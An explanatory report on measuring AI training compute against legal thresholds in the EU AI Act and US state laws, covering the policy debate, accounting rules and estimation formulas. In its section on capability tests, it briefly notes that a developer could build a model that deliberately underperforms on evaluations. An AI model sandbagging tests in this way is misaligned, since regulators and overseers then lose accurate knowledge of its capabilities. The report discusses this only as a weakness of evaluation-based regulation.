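# Measuring Training Compute for Regulatory Thresholds

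## Why some AI laws count training operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have used that number to decide which developers have extra legal duties. The duties apply to a developer whose model passes a set count, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California sets one at 10^26, ten times higher.

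The model behind a chatbot is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random, so the model produces nonsense. The computer feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, calculates how far off the prediction was (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Each round consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications on numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of operations rises with the number of parameters, because each word requires more arithmetic, and with the amount of text, because training takes more rounds.

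The total number of operations (FLOP) used in training is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses Nvidia's A100 AI chip as an example. Its peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at peak speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 4,000 for three months, and more in practice because real training never sustains peak speed. The paper estimates that the computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a cheap rental rate for a newer chip and excluding salaries and experiments.

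### The thresholds in law

The AI Act places some duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it.

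Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the statute itself sets a compute threshold for them. Under Article 51(2), a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider can contest this presumption under Article 52(2) by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, training data and number of users.

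A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Fines can now reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by late November 2026 its AI Office was briefing its scientific advisers on its first enforcement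 actions.

The 10^25 threshold has not changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, has the old number. Under paragraph 3, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". A review was reportedly among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note summarised at second hand in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

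The first US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including the results of adversarial safety tests and the measures protecting the model's parameters from theft. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*, 2024). This is unrelated to the Commission's 10^23 threshold, which concerns generality. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced it.

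The 10^26 figure remains in state law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before deploying it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

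### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for counting operations starts with a chain of correlations between compute and potential harm. Scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed across many training runs, link more compute to lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and because more people rely on them, their failures also do more harm.

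Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each link is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Proponents of using training compute give mostly practical reasons. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. Companies can estimate it before training starts, because they plan runs that use tens of millions of dollars of chip time, so regulators can require precautions during training as well as after it. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check compute usage without seeing the training data or the model's design. Developers cannot easily reduce compute to avoid the law, because with the same methods, less compute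 produces a weaker model. Because more compute costs more money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

Regulators could instead test what models can do. Capability tests are more closely related to risk, but Heim and Koessler list several problems with them. A test can rarely prove that a capability is absent, small changes in wording can greatly change the result, and a company can pick favourable tests or build a model that underperforms on them. Most importantly, the tests can only be run after a model is trained. Another alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in training methods, but there is no agreed measure of performance on which to base the adjustment. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

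They conclude from this that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Compute should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should decide which mitigation measures a developer must take. A few precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The EU already takes this approach in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, even though the user count doesn't indicate what the assessment will find.

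Heim and Koessler judge that the AI Act mostly fits this pattern, largely because of the right of rebuttal. The duty to mitigate systemic risk fits less well because it applies from the same threshold. They propose that the Act's codes of practice vary the required measures according to evaluation results.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Models far below either threshold already cause known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training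 data.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep beating big ones. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker attributes these results to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and better architectures.

These comparisons show less than they seem to because they rank models by parameters, while compute also depends on the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The comparisons also match newer models with older ones, which is good evidence that methods improve but doesn't show whether, among models built with the same methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable.

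Better training methods are a problem for a fixed compute threshold because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governance through compute. Estimates of how fast methods improve differ. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now would need 10^24 in about 27 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is a little over twofold a year, or nearly three years for a tenfold reduction in compute. Most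 of the gain came from a change of architecture that helps mainly in large training runs, so small models had gained much less.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, which is tenfold every 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore has two problems: more models exceed it each year, and the models just below it become more capable.

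Models also use computation after training, and some work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. The gains level off, so even unlimited computing time would not make a weak model match the strongest ones. Counting this computation would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer uses it, which is much harder to regulate than a property of the model.

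Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

Defenders accept much of the criticism but dispute what follows from it. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is only to filter which models regulators look at first. They describe improvements in training methods as gradual, so regulators can keep up by updating the number. In their view, harms that occur at every scale call for rules on all models or on particular uses. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from autumn 2024, argues that without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which startups could least afford. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) stresses that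 a mistake does little harm when the duty is only to register or report, because it just means that some company does more paperwork than the regulator intended.

That last argument is persuasive for the revoked US order, which mostly required reports. It is weaker for the AI Act, where crossing the threshold triggers evaluation and mitigation duties backed by large fines. Hooker's objection also still applies to dangerous models below the threshold. The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models, but that works only if someone notices them.

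### Where to put the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on the EU figure. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and does not speak for the Commission. Heim is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent check on the case for thresholds. The study recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It argues that the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, while the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. It suggests aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

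This seems to conflict with the argument that algorithmic progress calls for a lower threshold. The JRC study acknowledges the conflict and attributes it to the purpose of the rule. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain level of capability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to track the frontier, where unfamiliar dangers should appear first, has to rise as the frontier advances. The Act's definition refers to "the most advanced" models, which favours the second purpose.

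The study recommends that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. It also raises the option of a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

### Treating the threshold as a measurement

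Whatever the threshold, someone has to determine whether a model exceeds it. Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method was "not critical" while compute quadruples every year. At that rate, a twofold error equals only six months of growth. Their view is reasonable for sorting models roughly by size, but if a provider's estimate comes out at 9 × 10^24 operations, the same error can decide whether the heavier duties apply. Hooker and the JRC study disagree about much else, but both criticize the laws for not specifying clearly enough how to count.

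Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for such problems. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and a police radar measures a car at 52. The *measurand* is the quantity the radar is intended to measure, here the car's speed. The *measurement uncertainty* is the range of values that could reasonably be the true one, perhaps 49 to 55 km/h with this radar.

Suppose the driver was braking, and the car slowed from 56 to 48 while the radar was tracking it. Its speed could be the highest value, the average, or the value at a particular point on the road. Until the rule specifies which one counts, even a better radar could not settle the question. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* calls this *definitional uncertainty*, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured.

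The police still need a *decision rule* to decide whether to issue a fine. The term comes from the standards for testing laboratories and means a rule for taking uncertainty into account when judging whether someone has passed a limit. German police, for instance, subtract 3 km/h from most radar readings up to 100 km/h. In a 50 km/h zone, a reading of 52 then counts as 49 and the driver goes free, while a reading of 54 counts as 51 and brings a fine. Under a rule that took readings at face value, the police would fine both drivers.

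Under the AI Act, the quantity to be measured is cumulative training compute, and much of the difficulty is deciding which operations count toward it. Article 51(2) sets a threshold but gives no rule for handling measurement uncertainty when determining whether a model exceeds it, although the Commission's guidelines allow a 30 percent error margin in a provider's estimate.

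## What counts as training compute

To compare a model's training compute with the 10^25 threshold, a developer has to know what counts as one operation and which of its operations to include in the model's total. Neither is obvious, and existing rules differ most on which operations to include.

### Counting a single operation

The multiplications and additions in training mostly come in pairs called multiply-adds, in which an AI chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total in one step. Each pair usually counts as two operations. Chip makers use this convention when they state peak speeds, and it explains the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Some engineers count each pair as one operation, which halves the total. A training run of 9 × 10^24 multiply-adds is under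 the EU threshold of 10^25 operations if each counts once, but over it, at 1.8 × 10^25, if each counts twice. Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which supports counting each pair as two.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives all operations the same weight, whatever their numerical precision, even though lower precision makes chips faster. A chip that works with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones performs about twice as many operations per second, and 8-bit numbers roughly double the speed again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, also weights all operations equally, on the grounds that their number mainly drives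 capability. According to the JRC study, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers for the same number of operations.

The study departs from this rule for experimental models with one-bit parameters. These models replace most multiplications with additions, and the study suggests that their operation count could be about 38 times lower. It bases that factor on the electricity saved per operation, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally, regardless of how much power each uses. A run that would normally count as 10^25 operations would then count as about 2.6 × 10^23.

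Chips can also do arithmetic on integers. The US thresholds explicitly include integer operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission wants all operations counted equally "independently of floating-point precision", which doesn't settle whether integer operations count. The Frontier Model Forum would count both kinds of operation. The difference has little effect while developers train mainly in floating-point formats, but a developer that switched to integers could argue that most of its computation fell outside the EU count.

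### Recital 111 and four sets of rules

The EU AI Act's guidance on which activities to count is in *Recital 111*. According to the recital, the cumulative amount includes computation across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

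The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also lists exclusions, which it may change as technology evolves. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The same model can therefore have a higher training compute figure for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 threshold.

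For doubtful cases, the JRC study proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state. The study would also exempt developers from tracking in detail any techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. This exemption alone could determine whether a model is over the EU threshold. For example, a model with 8.5 × 10^24 operations of main training and 1.7 × 10^24 of minor techniques is over the threshold only if the minor techniques count.

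*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rules. It would count all the resources a developer uses in developing the final system, including those it buys from others. It exempts resources already openly available and work done only to reduce risks to society. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, so the paper and the Forum's brief come from opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

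| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | JRC study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, except training done only to reduce risk |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is not public, including discarded samples | No rule | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | Counts unless openly available |
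| Running a teacher for distillation | Counts under the general rule | No rule | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Excluded | No rule | Excluded if the teacher is frozen | Counts unless openly available |
| Training reward models | Excluded | No rule | Excluded unless the two models train together | Counts |
| Merged models | Sum of the parts | Sum, if trained further together | Sum, with any shared base counted once; main text and annex conflict on some combinations | Sum, except open parts |
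| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Excluded if only people learnt from them | Excluded | Excluded | Counts, with grey areas for basic research |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Excluded | No rule | Counts |

### Training the model itself

Nobody disputes that pre-training and the later stages that adjust the same parameters count as training compute. The later stages used to need very little compute. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training it, according to the JRC study. For DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, about 20 percent of training compute came after pre-training. Epoch AI, in a 2025 critique written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pre-training.

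Much of this growth is in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The attempts can take far more compute than the parameter updates. The JRC study gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on that move, so counting only the updates would leave out more than 99 percent of the operations. The study counts the search because the moves were useful mainly to that model at that stage of its training.

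During reinforcement learning, another model often scores the trained model's attempts. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report that follows the Commission's annex, lists 32 extra chips that ran an AI judge throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and counts their compute as a separate block. The Commission's exclusions cover training a judge but don't mention running one, so counting this compute seems right under its general rule.

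A plain sum also treats all these operations as equally valuable. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, using additional compute equal to less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Part of the gain came from o1 using more compute when answering, but Epoch AI estimates that spending that additional training compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

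Rule-makers also disagree about whether to count safety training. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude training that only reduces risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage such training. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an auditable report. The JRC study advises against any such exemption because safety techniques often also improve capabilities, and the two effects are rarely separable. The Commission exempts evaluations and adversarial testing, which leave the model unchanged, but counts everything that updates the parameters.

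### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

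As worded, the exemption seems to let a developer leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total by publishing the data before training on it. Casper and colleagues also propose exempting open resources, but to avoid this problem they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before development began, for example within six months.

The JRC study would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that could also train other models. It argues that nobody counts the production of ordinary datasets, and that an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which one. It also proposes treating companies that generate data in-house the same as those that buy it. The study acknowledges that recital 111 supports counting this compute. That is a serious problem for its proposal as a reading of the Act,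 because the recital explicitly mentions synthetic data generation.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls this an extreme case. Epoch AI also says the Biden order left out synthetic data. Developers use models for other work that the word "data" doesn't describe well, according to Epoch AI. They have models filter and rewrite training text, and for Kimi K2, models generated practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

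A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller threw away. The Commission's AI Office recognised this in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), its April draft of the guidelines, and proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the provider documented its method.

### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student often trains on soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Epoch AI separates the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce the labels, and to train the teacher. Training the teacher often takes the most compute, and the rules differ most in how they treat it.

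In distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The JRC study also excludes it if the teacher is frozen (its parameters no longer change), but counts the compute used to produce the soft labels. This is somewhat inconsistent with the study's exclusion of compute used to generate synthetic text, because a developer can store a frozen teacher's soft labels and use them for several compatible students, much as it can reuse text the teacher wrote.

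Casper and colleagues call the exclusion of teacher models' compute the "distillation loophole". A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a student model whose counted training compute is low. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs from its stronger R1, while the widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of R1. In an older example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the three jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical means of checking whether developers have used distillation to get around a threshold.

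The case for leaving teacher models out of the count is partly practical. The JRC study finds that it is exceptionally difficult to determine how much of the compute used for a teacher contributes to the quality of the data it produces, and warns that counting more broadly makes monitoring more expensive. A company that rents access to someone else's teacher usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates based on context and market prices, and they concede that detailed accounts would add to developers' paperwork and could expose sensitive information.

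If a teacher model's training compute counts in full toward its students, a teacher that took 4 × 10^25 operations would put each of them over the EU threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. Excluding the teacher's compute creates the opposite problem, because a strong student can stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a student individually, and a teacher sold in the EU has to meet the threshold duties itself, so this problem is greatest when a developer never releases the teacher.

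In its April draft of the guidelines, the AI Office proposed counting activities "directly feeding into the training of the model" and didn't mention teacher models. Casper and colleagues read the draft as including them and praised it for that. The Commission's final guidelines, from July, explicitly exclude them without giving a reason.

Reward models, which score a model's answers so that reinforcement learning can train it towards higher scores, raise a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to such models. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions, which predict how well an attempt will turn out. The JRC study, however, counts the compute used to train a helper model when it and the main model learn from each other, as in systems where one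 network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. By that logic, it would probably count a value function that trains alongside the main model.

### Merged models

Developers can also make a model by combining the parameters of existing models, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the compute used to make all the original models. The Frontier Model Forum does so only if the developer then trains the combined model further as a whole. A chatbot and its separate safety filter, by contrast, are two models, and the compute for each is counted separately.

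The JRC study also adds up the parts but counts any shared base once. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on a base model, makes two specialised versions using another 10^24 each, and averages them. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24, while counting it for each version gives 1.4 × 10^25. The Commission doesn't specify which method it means, although counting the same computation twice would be hard to defend.

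The study's main text and annex agree on this kind of merging but conflict on other combinations. In the main text's example, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the sub-networks process any given token. The main text recommends counting only the largest part's compute, 10^25 operations, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. It acknowledges that developers could hide compute this way but reports no evidence that they do. For models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, the annex counts every separately trained component. Applying that rule to the same ten models gives 10^26 operations.

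### Discarded and repeated work

Much of a developer's computation goes into versions it abandons. The Frontier Model Forum excludes these discarded branches because nothing from them goes directly into the final model. The JRC study compares them to published research, which also helps later models although its compute isn't added to theirs. Casper and colleagues regard excluding them as another way for developers to game the measurement, since large parts of a project could be left out, but they accept that it is unclear whether basic research should count.

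The AI Office's April draft excluded all computation before the large pre-training run. In July, the Commission replaced this cutoff with a test of how the computation contributed. Computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans" doesn't count, which excludes exploratory research and failed attempts at generating synthetic data. Combined with the rule on discarded samples, this means that a developer that generates a million samples and trains on one must count the compute used to generate all of them, but counts none of it if the experiment fails and it discards every sample.

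Training produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed later to work out the parameter updates. To save memory, developers often delete activations and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds about a third to the total, enough to raise 8 × 10^24 operations to 1.07 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude this recomputation, and the Forum explains that it doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues include it. They also count multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out, whereas the JRC study counts only operations on non-zero parameters.

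### One project, three totals

A hypothetical project shows how far the rules diverge. A developer trains a model using 8 × 10^24 operations. Part of the training text is private synthetic data generated by the developer's own unreleased teacher model, which has 4 × 10^11 active parameters. Training the teacher took 4 × 10^25 operations. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating the 5 × 10^12 tokens of synthetic text took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 operations.

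| Rules | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC study, annex | Training only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | Training and synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Training, synthetic data and the teacher's training | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The highest total is 6.5 times the lowest, even though every figure in the example is exact. Small changes to the project would also change the totals. If the teacher had instead processed the same number of tokens to produce soft labels, the JRC study's total would also be 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer had published the synthetic text first, the Commission's total would apparently fall to 8 × 10^24.

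Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of metrology, describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of a given quantity. Perfect logs from every chip would not change any of the three totals. Only a fuller definition can narrow the range. The Commission's annex provides one, and providers that follow it would have to treat this model as above the threshold. However, the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what recital 111 includes.

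## How training compute is estimated and how far estimates disagree

Once a developer knows which activities count, it must work out how many operations each one took. Profilers are software tools that measure a program while it runs. Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, reports that none of the profilers its researchers tried could count training operations reliably. They tended to overcount or undercount, and they ignored some operations altogether. Developers therefore calculate the total, either from the model's size and the amount of training text (the architecture-based approach) or from the number of chips and how long they ran (the hardware-based approach). The European Commission accepts both.

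### Estimating from the model's design

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) sets out the standard derivation. A language model consists mostly of layers that turn one list of numbers into another. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters. For each token, it performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two million operations. Processing a token (the forward pass) therefore takes about two operations per parameter.

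Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 per parameter. Changing the parameters takes a few more, but this happens only once per batch of text, and a batch in a large run contains millions of tokens. The total is about 6 operations per parameter per token:

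C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6PD operations, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The factor of 6 holds only for tokens that go through both a forward and a backward pass. In an example from the JRC study, one stage of training for Tülu 405B ran 150 million tokens through the model being trained (6 operations per parameter per token) and through a frozen copy used for comparison, which needs only the forward pass (2 operations). The total is 8 × 1.5 × 10^8 × 4.05 × 10^11, or about 5 × 10^20 operations.

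A developer knows P and D almost exactly but can still use the wrong value for P. For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates compute for a range of open models this way. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so using the total would make the compute estimate 23 times too high. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total, but they offer the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

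Researchers also differ on whether P includes the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers by lookup, without any arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while the later Chinchilla scaling study counted it (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). The choice matters for small models but changes the total by less than 1 percent for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

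D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

### Attention and the Commission's footnote

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and their number grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the extra cost in the forward pass at 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token. Context length is the number of tokens the model processes together, and width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A standard model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the rest of the forward pass takes about 24 × layers × width² operations. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the fraction that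 attention adds:

context length ÷ (12 × width)

In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 percent to the total on texts of 8,192 tokens and 67 percent on texts of 131,072 tokens. The share can be smaller when developers stop the model from comparing tokens across separate documents, as some do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that attention made up about 2 percent of the operations in pre-training.

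Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because their models' width was far greater than one twelfth of the context length. Footnote 13 of the Commission's annex misstates this condition. It says attention is negligible whenever the number of *parameters*, rather than the width, is far greater than one twelfth of the context length.

A model with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, easily passes the Commission's test but fails the original one, because its width is less than one twelfth of the text length (about 10,900). Attention would take about 2.7 times as many operations as everything else, so 6PD would leave out nearly three quarters of the total. This error matters little in pre-training on texts of ordinary length, but it could matter more as developers train models to reason at length. The JRC study advises using a more detailed formula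 if training moves mainly to texts of over 100,000 tokens.

### Estimating from chip time

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their theoretical peak speed in FLOP/s and U the utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved.

The number of chips, N, is easy to establish, although it can change during a run. The Commission tells developers to calculate compute separately for each period in which the number of chips is constant, then add up the results. Breakdowns are frequent but have little effect on the total. The JRC study estimates about one every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. During Llama 3's training, a chip failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1 percent.

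The running time, L, is harder to handle because it has to cover the same period as the utilisation, U. The Beam developers measured a utilisation of 21 percent when pre-training was running steadily, but 18 percent once they included the slow periods after restarts. Multiplying the whole running time by 21 percent would overstate the total by about 17 percent.

H, the chip's peak speed, comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several speeds. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Data sheets also give a higher speed for calculations that skip parameters set to zero, but Epoch AI considers that speed relevant only when running a finished model. Using the wrong speed can double the estimate. When a chip works in several number formats at once, the JRC study recommends using the peak speed for the smallest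 format, which may overstate the total.

### Why utilisation is the weakest input

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish. The JRC study gives a typical utilisation of 20 to 60 percent for language models, so guessing the utilisation could make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of three.

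Developers also use "utilisation" to mean different things. The most common measure in research papers is model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's design requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts everything the chips calculate, including recomputed activations. For one run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives a hardware utilisation of 57.8 percent and a model utilisation of 46.2 percent. Using the hardware figure instead of the model figure would raise the estimate of training compute by 25 percent.

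Utilisation can also mean the share of time a chip is busy, however slowly it is working. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, defines it as the fraction of available chip time "spent actively computing". A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory could count as busy 95 percent of the time while running at 20 percent of its peak speed.

In its guidelines, the Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. The guidelines exclude recomputed activations from the compute total, so only model FLOP utilisation is consistent with the rest of the annex, but developers have to infer this.

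The peak speed used in an estimate can also vary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured speed of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, which is 56 percent of the chip's theoretical peak but 70 percent of the 794.5 trillion it can reach in practice. Either percentage gives the right total when multiplied by the matching peak, but combining 70 percent with the theoretical peak gives a total 25 percent too high.

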